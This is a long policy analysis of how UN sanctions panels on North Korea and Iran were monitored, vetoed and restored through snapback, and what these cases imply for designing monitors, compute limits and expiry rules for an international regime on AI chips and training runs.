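| United Arab Emirates | 36th, 899 | One |
| Malaysia | 40th, 882 | None |
| Brazil | 50th, 793 | All three |
| Thailand | Outside the top 50 | Two |
| Indonesia | Outside the top 50 | One |

Singapore does very well on both measures and is still a center of the suspected chip trade. One reason is that a busy port gives smugglers more traffic to hide in. Another is that American chip rules don't bind other countries. Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, and its 2025 case against suspected chip smugglers rests on fraud charges. Malaysia went further in July 2025 by requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

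A binding UN list would remove the legal excuse, but each hub would still need people to enforce it. Even in the United States, BIS has only 500 to 600 employees, and as of 2024 one overseas officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress gave the agency $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million. That budget would buy roughly 7,500 H100s at about $31,000 each, less than 2% of the number that smugglers are estimated to have taken into China in two years.

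A 1% fee on the sale of a million H100s would raise about $310 million, which is more than the agency's entire budget and could easily pay for more inspectors. Governments could spend part of it on customs staff in the hubs.

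## Expert panels and the vetoes that ended them

Governments that report to the 1718 Committee describe their own enforcement, and few admit to violations. From 2009 to 2024, the committee also had a panel of experts that looked for violations itself.

### How the North Korea panel worked

The panel began with seven members, and resolution 2094 added an eighth in 2013. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General appointed the experts in consultation with the committee, which directed their work. Each expert covered a field such as missiles, customs, finance or shipping. Japan, South Korea and the Council's five permanent members each always had an expert on the panel (Green, Gowan and Ungar, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, 2024). In 2018 the eighth expert was South African.

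Many investigations began with intelligence that governments had edited to protect their sources. The experts had to corroborate it before publishing it, according to 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). Its author, the former British diplomat Eric Penton-Voak, coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023. The UN Panel of Experts (2011) also reported consulting governments, inspecting seized goods and interviewing specialists.

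Before the panel named a person, company or government in a report, it wrote to offer them a chance to explain. Penton-Voak recalls that during his two years, neither the smugglers nor the governments that helped them ever gave a useful answer.

The panel had more success with organizations that cared about their reputation. SWIFT, the Belgium-based network through which banks send each other payment messages, was still serving several North Korean banks that the UN had designated. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, told Wit (2024) in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* that she had corresponded with SWIFT at length without result. The panel then described the case in its 2017 report, and after heavy press coverage SWIFT cut the banks off. Publicity would not have worked on a shell company, which has no reputation to lose.

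The experts could publish a report only if they all agreed to it. Penton-Voak writes that the Russian and Chinese experts used this rule to exclude whole investigations and weaken the analysis in others. Governments then shared less intelligence, because the panel could not use the best of it. In 2021, however, the Chinese expert let a report go ahead but added dissenting footnotes, which Green and colleagues call highly unusual. Other experts moved sensitive material into the annexes, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt says are often the most interesting part of the reports.

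Western governments also put pressure on the experts. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says the SWIFT case dismayed those governments, and that the United States disliked her section on how sanctions delayed humanitarian aid. She says the panel lost its independence around 2019. The United States tried to install someone who had represented it on the 1718 Committee, China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries followed. In 2023 China insisted that the panel could continue only if a new coordinator replaced Penton-Voak, according to USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*.

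The panel usually reported twice a year and produced 20 reports in all. Each went to the committee and the Council before publication, which gave many diplomats a chance to leak it. Reuters quoted from the last report before it was published, as iTnews Asia's *UN experts investigate 58 cyberattacks by North Korea* shows. After a leak in 2023, Chinese officials questioned whether the experts respected their duty of confidentiality.

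Penton-Voak writes that after 2017 the committee took no concrete action on any of the panel's recommendations about enforcing the sanctions. Banks and insurers relied on the reports much more, using the names, ship details and account numbers in them to turn away suspicious customers. Many governments also used them to improve their customs controls. The panel therefore had most of its influence through its published reports, which is why the rule that all eight experts must agree did so much damage.

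### The last report

The panel's final report, dated March 7, 2024, runs to 615 pages. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) summarizes its main findings:

- North Korean tankers made 87 fuel deliveries to the country's ports by the end of September 2023. They probably brought in two or three times the annual cap of 500,000 barrels. It was the sixth year in a row in which North Korea had probably exceeded the cap.
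- The panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which had earned North Korea about $3 billion in six years. Seventeen thefts in 2023 may have brought in $750 million.
- Some governments believed that cybertheft provided half of North Korea's foreign income and 40% of the money for its weapons programs.

The panel also found that North Korea was making more of its own missile parts. But it probably still had to import some of the materials for solid rocket fuel, according to Davenport (2024), in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Export control officials can use findings like this to decide which shipments to look for.

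The most sensitive pages concerned Russia. Governments gave the panel evidence that the Angara, a Russian ship known to carry ammunition, had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia, including 300 that reached a Russian naval facility on September 12, 2023. Other information suggested that trains then took the cargo to a military depot near the front in Ukraine. If the containers held weapons, Russia had violated resolutions it had voted for, but nobody outside the two countries had seen inside them, so the case was circumstantial, though very strong.

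On March 20 the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024) told governments that the panel's work was "crucial to the success of the Committee". Eight days later Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended the panel.

### The veto of March 28, 2024

The Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. Russia and China voted for renewal in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in March 2023.

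On February 26, 2024, the United States circulated a draft resolution to renew the panel's mandate. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes what China and Russia wanted in return. China proposed that the panel report once a year instead of twice, and that the committee endorse each report before it went to the Council. Because the committee works by consensus, China could then have blocked any report it disliked.

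Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them. The North Korea sanctions have no end date, and the United States can veto any resolution to lift them. Under the proposal, Russia could have ended them in 2025 by vetoing their renewal. The United States refused, and Green and colleagues think Russia designed the proposal to fail.

The United States made several smaller concessions in its later drafts. The panel's midterm report would become confidential, the committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and the Council would declare itself ready to review the sanctions by April 2025. Washington, Tokyo and Seoul hoped these concessions would persuade China to restrain Russia. Chinese diplomats replied that they could not stop a Russian veto.

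Thirteen members voted for the draft, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The mandate expired on April 30. The sanctions and the 1718 Committee remained in place, but the committee lost its investigators.

Russia's ambassador justified the veto by arguing that the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims and burdened ordinary North Koreans, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. He also said the panel had become a Western weapon that relied on biased information and poor photographs. China agreed that sanctions should not last indefinitely. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed", and the American delegate said Russia was silencing the panel because it had begun to report on Russia's own violations.

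Russia's argument is partly true. The sanctions had not stopped North Korea's weapons programs, and Penton-Voak accepts that the panel used Western information. But he adds that the panel corroborated this information and repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own, which neither supplied. The sanctions' failure is also a reason to change them, and the Council would need evidence to do that well.

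The timing supports the American explanation. Russia had tolerated the panel through the first year of the war in Ukraine, but after the March 2023 renewal the panel began to trace North Korean weapons to Russia. In August 2023 Russia had already vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, whose own panel had reported on the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary force.

### The Iran panel that never met

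The UN closed its expert panel on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal. When snapback restored the old sanctions in September 2025, it also restored the panel's mandate for a year, according to the governments that consider snapback valid. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Appointments needed consensus, as Nichols reports, so Russia and China could keep the panel empty without casting a veto.

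The mandate was due to expire on September 26, 2026. On September 17, eleven Council members voted for an American draft to extend it for another year. Russia and China vetoed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the draft had no legal basis because the sanctions had never validly returned. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, answered that Russia and China wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran.

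The veto changed little in practice, since the panel had no members. Refusing to appoint experts works as well as a veto and attracts much less attention, because it needs no public vote. Locetta said such refusals had also delayed or prevented appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. Anadolu Agency reported that, after the vote, the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on appointing a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list.

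### Eleven governments outside the UN

After the 2024 veto, diplomats considered two ways to replace the North Korea panel. The UN General Assembly could have created a new panel by majority vote, since no state has a veto there. But Green and colleagues report that Japan and South Korea doubted enough of the Assembly's 193 members would vote for one. Many members regarded North Korea as a distant problem and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia over it. The other option was a coalition outside the UN, which became the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

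The members of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They pool their own information, including intelligence, and combine it with published sources. Each MSMT report covers one subject, whereas the UN panel's reports covered every kind of violation. The first, in May 2025, dealt with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. A report in October 2025 covered cybertheft and North Koreans who do IT work under false identities.

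The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* on September 16, 2026. The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, although the Council had ordered all North Korean workers sent home by the end of 2019. These workers earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and the government takes 80% to 90% of their wages. Some build military drones at Alabuga in Russia, and Russia has disguised others as students.

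Before publication, the team notified 35 countries of its findings and printed the replies that contained new information. It also offered to publicize the efforts of any government that investigated or sent workers home. This is a more generous version of the UN panel's letters, and it probably works best on governments that did not know about the workers.

Most of the workers, however, are in two countries that knew very well. The team estimates that China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. Subtracting these from the totals leaves very few for all the other countries together:

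35,600 − (20,000 + 15,000) = 600

101,280 − (70,000 + 30,000) = 1,280

China and Russia host more than 98% of North Korea's overseas workers. Even if every other country sent its North Korean workers home, North Korea would lose very little income.

The MSMT can at least report these findings, which Russian and Chinese experts could have kept out of a UN report. No government can end the team with a veto. Its members probably also share more intelligence with each other than they gave the UN panel, because no Russian or Chinese expert sees it.

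The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is less credible than the UN panel. Its members are the United States and ten allies or close partners, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the UN panel, expected the team to struggle for legitimacy because it has no Security Council mandate, according to RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024). Russia already accused the UN panel of serving the West, and that charge is harder to answer when the investigators are Western governments. North Korea called the team a "ghost group" and its inquiries unlawful interference, according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

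North Korea would have objected to any monitor, so its opinion matters less than that of governments with no stake in the dispute. A customs service in Africa could treat a UN report as the findings of an organization its country belongs to, but it may see an MSMT report as a request from Washington. The team has had more effect on its own members and their partners. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a joint statement that cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

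### How to keep an AI monitor alive

A monitor for AI chips and data centers would eventually report something that embarrasses a powerful government. Such a government had four opportunities to stop the UN panels.

| Step | Who could block it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the mandate | One permanent member of the Council | North Korea panel, 2024; Iran panel, 2026 |
| Appointing the experts | One of the committee's 15 members | Iran panel, 2025 to 2026 |
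| Publishing a finding | One of the panel's own experts | North Korea panel's investigations |
| Acting on a finding | One of the committee's 15 members | North Korea panel's recommendations after 2017 |

The easiest improvement is a standing mandate, which continues until the Council votes to end it, so that a single veto could preserve a monitoring panel rather than close it. If the North Korea panel had had one, Russia would have needed nine votes to abolish it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the attempt. The Council set a precedent after the 1991 Gulf War, when it sent weapons inspectors to Iraq under a mandate with no expiry date. It had to pass another resolution, in 2007, to disband their successors.

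The Iran panel had a valid mandate for a year but no members, so a standing mandate would not have saved it. A resolution on AI would therefore also need a rule for appointments. The Secretary-General's candidates could take office after 30 days unless a majority of the committee objected. A majority of the experts should be able to publish a report, with any dissent attached, as the Chinese expert's footnotes were in 2021. The panel's funding should come from a source that no single government controls.

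China and the United States, which have the leading AI developers, would have to accept all of this in advance. They might do so for a monitor of a third country's AI program, but they are much less likely to create an investigator they cannot stop, which might later investigate them.

A body created by treaty doesn't need the Security Council to renew its mandate. The IAEA has its own statute, and the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create a similar agency for AI. The host country can still shut inspectors out. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Unlike the UN panels, the agency still exists and can report that it has lost access.

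A coalition is the quickest to set up. Members of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) announced it less than six months after the UN panel on North Korea ended. A coalition lasts as long as its members fund it, but it has no right to enter other countries' territory.

### What each monitor could see

These three kinds of monitor would also have very different views of chips and data centers.

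| | Council panel | Treaty body | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Whatever governments hand over, plus seized chips | Declarations by all members | Members' own export records |
| Data centers | Satellite images; visits if the host agrees | Regular inspections in member countries | Satellite images and intelligence; inspections at home |
| Training runs | Little, without a whistleblower | Operators' records and monitoring equipment in member countries | Little outside its own members |

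A coalition would be most effective at monitoring chip sales. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) already includes all the main chip-supplying governments except Taiwan. If a similar group formed for AI, with Taiwan as a partner, it could track where nearly every advanced chip first went without help from other governments. The MSMT has no such advantage with North Korean workers, who mostly go to countries outside the group. The coalition could not track chips after resale on its own, so it would also need hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia as members.

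Data centers are harder to watch from outside. Satellites can spot a gigawatt campus by its size, power lines and cooling equipment. But 758 H100s, the most that the American rule on rented chips allows without a license, fit into 95 servers and could sit in an ordinary office building. Even at a large site, a photograph does not show which chips are inside or what they are doing. The UN panel could not see inside the Angara's containers either, but it could follow them to a depot. Satellites cannot follow a finished AI model that leaves a data center over a cable.

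Only on-site inspectors can fill this gap, and normally only a treaty body would have the right to send them. They could count chips, check serial numbers and compare the operator's records with the building's electricity use. The Security Council could give a panel the same right, as it did in Iraq. But Iraq had just lost a war when the Council did this, and it still kept inspectors out for almost four years from the end of 1998.

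A monitor would also have to report much faster than the UN panel did. A cluster of 758 H100s could finish a training run at MIRI's proposed limit in 15 days. A panel that reports every six months would usually describe such a run long after it had ended. The North Korea panel could not agree on whether it was allowed to report on single missile launches. South Korea tried to settle the question in the 2024 draft, but China and Russia objected, and the United States weakened the wording. An AI monitor's mandate should state that the monitor may report a suspected training run immediately.

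Confidentiality would matter more than it did for North Korea, because a leak from a data center could include trade secrets or the model itself, while a leaked sanctions report mostly embarrasses people. Inspectors should therefore take away only a few agreed measurements, such as the number of chips and how heavily the operator uses them.

Lawsuits could be a particular problem for a coalition. Penton-Voak says UN status largely protected the panel from the lawyers of companies it named, and warns that a body outside the UN would need expensive legal help. Some companies in the chip trade have far more money for lawyers than a North Korean front company does. An AI monitor would also have to hire engineers who could earn much more at an AI developer. It could not make do, as the UN panel did, with obsolete computers and a staff of mostly diplomats and former officials.

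Governments could set up more than one of these bodies. A coalition of chip suppliers could start a register of chips now, without a treaty or a vote in the Council. If a treaty followed, its inspectors could use the register to check what members declared, while the coalition monitored countries that stayed out.

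## Expiry dates and the automatic return of sanctions on Iran

Russia could close the North Korea panel with one veto because the panel's mandate had an expiry date. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators put expiry dates on the sanctions themselves. They also created snapback, a procedure that let a single government restore the earlier sanctions.

### A ten-year timetable

The Security Council adopted resolution 2231 unanimously on July 20, 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal, milder restrictions replaced the six earlier resolutions. The end dates of these restrictions were counted from October 18, 2015, 90 days after the vote.

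| End date | Years | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2020 | 5 | Embargo on heavy weapons for Iran and on all arms from Iran; travel ban |
| October 18, 2023 | 8 | Ban on missile technology; asset freeze; request that Iran not work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons |
| October 18, 2025 | 10 | Controls on nuclear goods, including the procurement channel; snapback itself; the Council's work on Iran's nuclear program |

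Under the resolution, most restrictions would end on a fixed date or when the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion", whichever came first. That conclusion is a formal finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use. The agency never reached it, and the restrictions due to expire in 2020 and 2023 ended on schedule without it.

The text of the deal, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, explains why both sides accepted time limits. Iran expected its program to grow gradually into a commercial one and wanted eventually to be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. The other governments expected years of compliance to give them confidence in Iran's intentions. The exact dates were also a compromise, since Iran, Russia and China had wanted the arms embargo to end immediately.

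Some of Iran's promises were to last longer than the Council's power to enforce them. Iran agreed to offer its surplus heavy water for export for 15 years, until January 2031, but governments could use snapback only until October 2025.

### What followed the first two dates

The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its nuclear limits the following year, but the expiry dates stayed the same. On August 14, 2020, the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, the other eleven members abstained, and the embargo ended that October.

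Two years later, Russia began buying Iranian drones. The arms embargo would have plainly prohibited this, but it had expired. Western governments had to rely on the missile restrictions, which covered some drones and were due to expire in a year.

When the UN missile restrictions on Iran ended in October 2023, the European Union and the United Kingdom kept their own nuclear and missile sanctions, including some that the 2015 nuclear deal required the EU to lift that day. They argued that Iran had been violating the deal since 2019. Their decision limited the effect of the expiry in Europe but could not bind Russia or China. It also gave Russia a legal argument that it used against them two years later.

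### How snapback works

The deal has its own process for disputes. A commission of the parties has 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has up to five more to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint is still unresolved, the government that made it can go to the Security Council:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
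2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
4. If it does not adopt the resolution, the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The notifying government can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved.

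This procedure reverses the usual effect of the veto. Normally, Russia could veto new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, because it would not require a resolution.

Snapback also restores every measure in the six resolutions, however small the violation, including the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran had warned that it would treat even a partial return of the sanctions as grounds to stop honoring the deal.

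The restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed earlier, as long as those contracts are consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. Read literally, this condition leaves many of the sales that the deal had made legal unprotected.

### The American attempt of 2020

Six days after losing the vote on the arms embargo, the United States tried to trigger snapback. It had left the deal two years before but argued that it still qualified as a participant because paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 lists it as one.

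Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members held that the notice was invalid, as Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi recalled in a letter quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. Most members rejected the US position because Washington had announced that it was ending its participation. The Council's president replied on August 25 that the Council was not in a position to act, and the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions. Washington declared them back in force that September anyway, but the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

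Sanctions on Iran were supposed to return automatically, but this depended on people accepting that the process had been triggered. The Security Council's president did not put a resolution to a vote, and UN officials did not revive the sanctions list.

### Thirty days in 2025

By September 2025, Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to France, Germany and the United Kingdom, the three European governments in the deal. In July, they had offered to postpone the deadline for snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to IAEA inspectors and addressed its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer, and on August 28 they notified the Council.

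They could not have waited much longer, because the snapback process took 30 days and the option to use it expired on October 18. They had to give notice by mid-September. Russia was also due to hold the Council's presidency in October and could have tried to obstruct a vote.

South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, put the required resolution to a vote on September 19. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four votes in favor, the resolution would have failed even if no member had a veto.

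A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 until April 18, 2026, with a further extension possible. The text, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), called for new negotiations but did not mention the European notice. It too received four votes in favor and nine against.

Negotiations continued almost until the deadline. Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian said that the West had demanded all of Iran's enriched uranium in exchange for 90 days of relief. Araghchi suggested that Iran and France had made progress on a compromise but that France could not get American approval (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The six resolutions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on September 27 (midnight GMT).

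Iran said it would suspend its September 9 arrangement with the IAEA for renewed inspections, but would not leave the NPT. The return of sanctions therefore did not help inspectors find Iran's uranium, and may have made their work harder.

### Whether snapback was valid

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. At a Council meeting on March 12, 2026, Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback because they had broken the deal themselves (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). It said they had failed to give Iran the economic benefits they had promised and had kept their sanctions after October 2023. Russia cited the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that violates an agreement cannot use its provisions against others.

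Russia also argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute process. The Europeans say they invoked it in 2020, but Russia says procedural problems kept it from starting. In Russia's view, the notice of August 2025 was therefore void, the vote of September 19 had no effect, and resolution 2231 expired in October as planned. Russia added that UN officials, by restoring the sanctions list, broke Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from governments.

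Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. France noted that both the Secretariat and the IAEA had accepted the return of the earlier resolutions. If the notice was valid, the expiry date doesn't matter, because paragraph 9 cancels the expiry once snapback takes effect.

The Europeans have the stronger case on the text. Paragraph 11 of resolution 2231, which "decides" that a notice leads to a vote, does not require the notifying government to finish the dispute process first, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to use it. Russia's best evidence is in the deal itself, which says that a notice should describe the government's good-faith efforts to exhaust the process. The clean hands argument is weaker, since the resolution does not require the notifying government to have kept its own commitments,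 and Iran had broken its commitments for years.

But both outcomes depended on other states' support as well as the text. The United States also had an argument based on the literal text in 2020, and it failed because almost nobody accepted it. Araghchi compared the two attempts and argued that the Council was again divided, but the division was very different. Thirteen members rejected the notice in 2020, while only four voted to keep the sanctions lifted in 2025, and the Secretariat acted on that result.

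### Sanctions that only some governments apply

The European Union restored the UN's list of sanctioned names to its own law within two days. In June 2026, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Latvia in calling on all states to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates' support is especially useful because Dubai is a major trading hub for Iran.

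Russia has kept trading arms with Iran. At the March meeting, the American representative said that Russia had supplied attack helicopters earlier in the year, in violation of resolution 1929. An arms embargo that Russia and China ignore has limited use, since they are the countries most likely to sell Iran heavy weapons.

The revived 1737 Committee has done little. By March 2026 it had received and approved some requests for exemptions, according to the United States. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China must have at least allowed them, even though they say the committee doesn't exist. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out that the committee, unlike the panel, has no fixed term, so Russia and China cannot end it by vetoing a renewal. They can still keep it from working, and in March they blocked its 90-day report, as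 Security Council Report notes.

Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, said he would judge snapback by whether the West could recreate the panel (RFE/RL, 2025). By that standard, snapback failed, because the panel never had any members.

The dispute also hurt other sanctions regimes by keeping the Council from appointing chairs for any of its committees until at least mid-August 2026. Massoud reports that the ten elected members and the five countries due to join in 2027 called this the longest such delay in the Council's history. The Council's monthly presidents had to chair the committees in the meantime, including the one on North Korea. Russia blames Western governments for tying the other appointments to the Iran post, while most other members blame those who refuse to fill that post.

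A disputed return also makes UN sanctions less useful in negotiations, because Iran has less reason to give up enrichment to get them lifted if Russia and China already treat them as void.

### Expiry rules for AI limits

Governments drafting a resolution on AI would have to decide what happens if the Council later fails to agree. The Iran and North Korea cases provide four models.

| Rule | If the Council adopts nothing | Effect of one veto | Example |
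|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Limits continue | Keeps the limits | North Korea sanctions |
| Fixed expiry | Limits end on a set date | Prevents an extension | Iran arms embargo, 2020 |
| Periodic renewal | Limits end at the next deadline | Ends the limits | North Korea panel, 2024 |
| Automatic return | Lifted limits come back after a notice | Brings the limits back | Iran snapback, 2025 |

The best argument for a fixed expiry date is that nobody knows which AI systems will be dangerous in five years, so a permanent limit might outlast the reason for it. An expiry date also makes a limit easier to accept, as it did for Iran. But a compute limit left unchanged for five years would become far too loose well before it expired. Once it did, developers who had been collecting chips could start much larger training runs the same day.

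Periodic renewal gives governments regular chances to correct mistakes, but at each vote any permanent member can also end the limits or demand something in return for renewing them. With annual renewal, a limit would have to survive ten such votes to last as long as resolution 2231 was meant to.

A better approach would separate the ban from its numbers. The ban on large training runs could have no end date, while the compute limit halved every eight months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls at that rate, so the limit would stay about equally strict even if governments couldn't agree on anything. But if the compute needed halves every 14 months, the slowest rate in their range, the limit would be about 2.4 times stricter than intended after two years. A technical body should therefore be able to correct the schedule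 by majority vote, without the Council's consent.

The ban also needs a way to end. The Council could end it once inspectors found that developers could reliably keep more powerful models under control. Resolution 2231 had a similar condition, the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, but meeting it could only end the restrictions early. If the Council wants both a date and a condition, the ban should last until the later of the two.

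Automatic return of sanctions would be most useful after the Council had relaxed a ban. Suppose it allowed a sanctioned country to buy AI chips again in exchange for inspections, and the country then expelled the inspectors. A snapback clause would restore the ban even if a permanent member wanted to protect the country.

The timing would have to be much faster than for Iran. The dispute process and the notice period together took up to 65 days, unless the parties agreed to extend the talks:

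15 + 15 + 5 + 30 = 65 days

A cluster of 758 H100s could finish four training runs at MIRI's proposed limit in that time. All states should therefore stop delivering chips and renting out computing to the country on the day of the notice, and resume both if the complaint is resolved. Even then, a developer would keep the chips and models it already had, just as Iran still had its enriched uranium when the sanctions returned.

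The clause should also settle the questions that resolution 2231 left open. It should specify that a government that leaves the agreement loses the right to give notice, and whether a government must complete the dispute process before giving notice. It could authorize the Secretary-General to certify within five days that a notice is valid, which would address Russia's complaint that UN officials acted without authority. To prevent abuse, it could require notices from two governments, or from one government and the inspectors. Russia and China are unlikely to accept a new snapback clause easily after their experience with Iran, but clear conditions would make it harder for them to deny that the clause had been used.

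Finally, an AI version should allow sanctions to return in part. The Europeans accused Iran of violations from 2019 but waited until 51 days before the deadline to use snapback. One likely reason is that it would restore every sanction at once and probably destroy what was left of the deal. For AI, a first violation could halt new chip deliveries, and a second could also cut off rented computing. Governments would probably be more willing to impose a smaller penalty early, before the country had trained the model that worried them.

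## What the sanctions achieved

Governments argued over the return of the Iran sanctions in 2025 without having agreed on what the sanctions achieved the first time. The answer depends largely on which aim the sanctions are judged against. Sanctions can coerce a government into changing its policy, as the Security Council tried to do when it demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. They can constrain a government by making forbidden work slower and more expensive. A ban on centrifuge parts, for example, might delay Iran's program by years even if its policy stayed the same. Sanctions can also signal to a government, and to others that might follow its example, that it has broken an international norm.

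### The record of UN sanctions

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a network of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, rated all 23 sets of targeted sanctions that the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014, with a separate rating for each aim. Because the Security Council often changed its sanctions, the researchers divided the 23 sets into 63 episodes. A new episode normally begins when a resolution changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions, or how strictly states must enforce them.

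The researchers scored both how far the UN got what it wanted and how much its sanctions contributed. If a rebel group gave up only because it was losing a war, the sanctions got no credit. Biersteker and Hudáková (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, give the overall results:

| Aim | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% |
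| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Seven of the episodes concerned North Korea or Iran, and the researchers did not rate any of them effective on any aim.

| Episode | Coerce | Constrain | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2006–2009 | Mixed | Ineffective | Mixed |
| North Korea, 2009–2013 | Ineffective | Mixed | Mixed |
| North Korea, from 2013 | Ineffective | Mixed | Mixed |
| Iran, 2006–2007 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Mixed |
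| Iran, 2007–2008 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Mixed |
| Iran, 2008–2009 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Mixed |
| Iran, from 2009 | Ineffective | Mixed | Mixed |

The one mixed rating for coercion probably reflects the talks of 2007 and 2008, when North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and blew up the cooling tower. It restarted the work after the talks collapsed. For both countries, the ratings for constraint improved in the later episodes, when the sanctions were heavier.

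These ratings are a poor guide to the two sanctions regimes as a whole because the data end in 2014. They leave out the 2015 deal with Iran and the sectoral bans on North Korea, which were the biggest tests of the sanctions.

North Korea was always an unpromising target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and when do sanctions work?* reports that sanctions succeed almost half the time when the lost trade is worth more than 10% of the target's economy, compared with a third overall. Only China trades that much with North Korea. About 40% of successes come in the first year, before the target has found other suppliers and customers, but the UN Security Council waited almost ten years to restrict North Korea's main exports. One-party states and governments with a strong ideology are also especially hard to coerce.

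### North Korea's trade and its weapons

The sectoral bans had a much larger effect on trade than the earlier sanctions did. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, estimates North Korea's trade mainly from its partners' figures, which miss most smuggling:

| Year | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2021 | $0.08 billion | $0.6 billion |
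| 2024 | $0.36 billion | $2.3 billion |

North Korea's exports fell by more than 90% in two years. They had fallen further by 2021, mostly because the country had closed its own border to keep out COVID-19.

The bans evidently hurt North Korea. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States would lift the main economic parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. The United States refused because North Korea would have kept its weapons and its other nuclear sites. Kim's offer was the closest the sectoral sanctions came to changing North Korea's policy.

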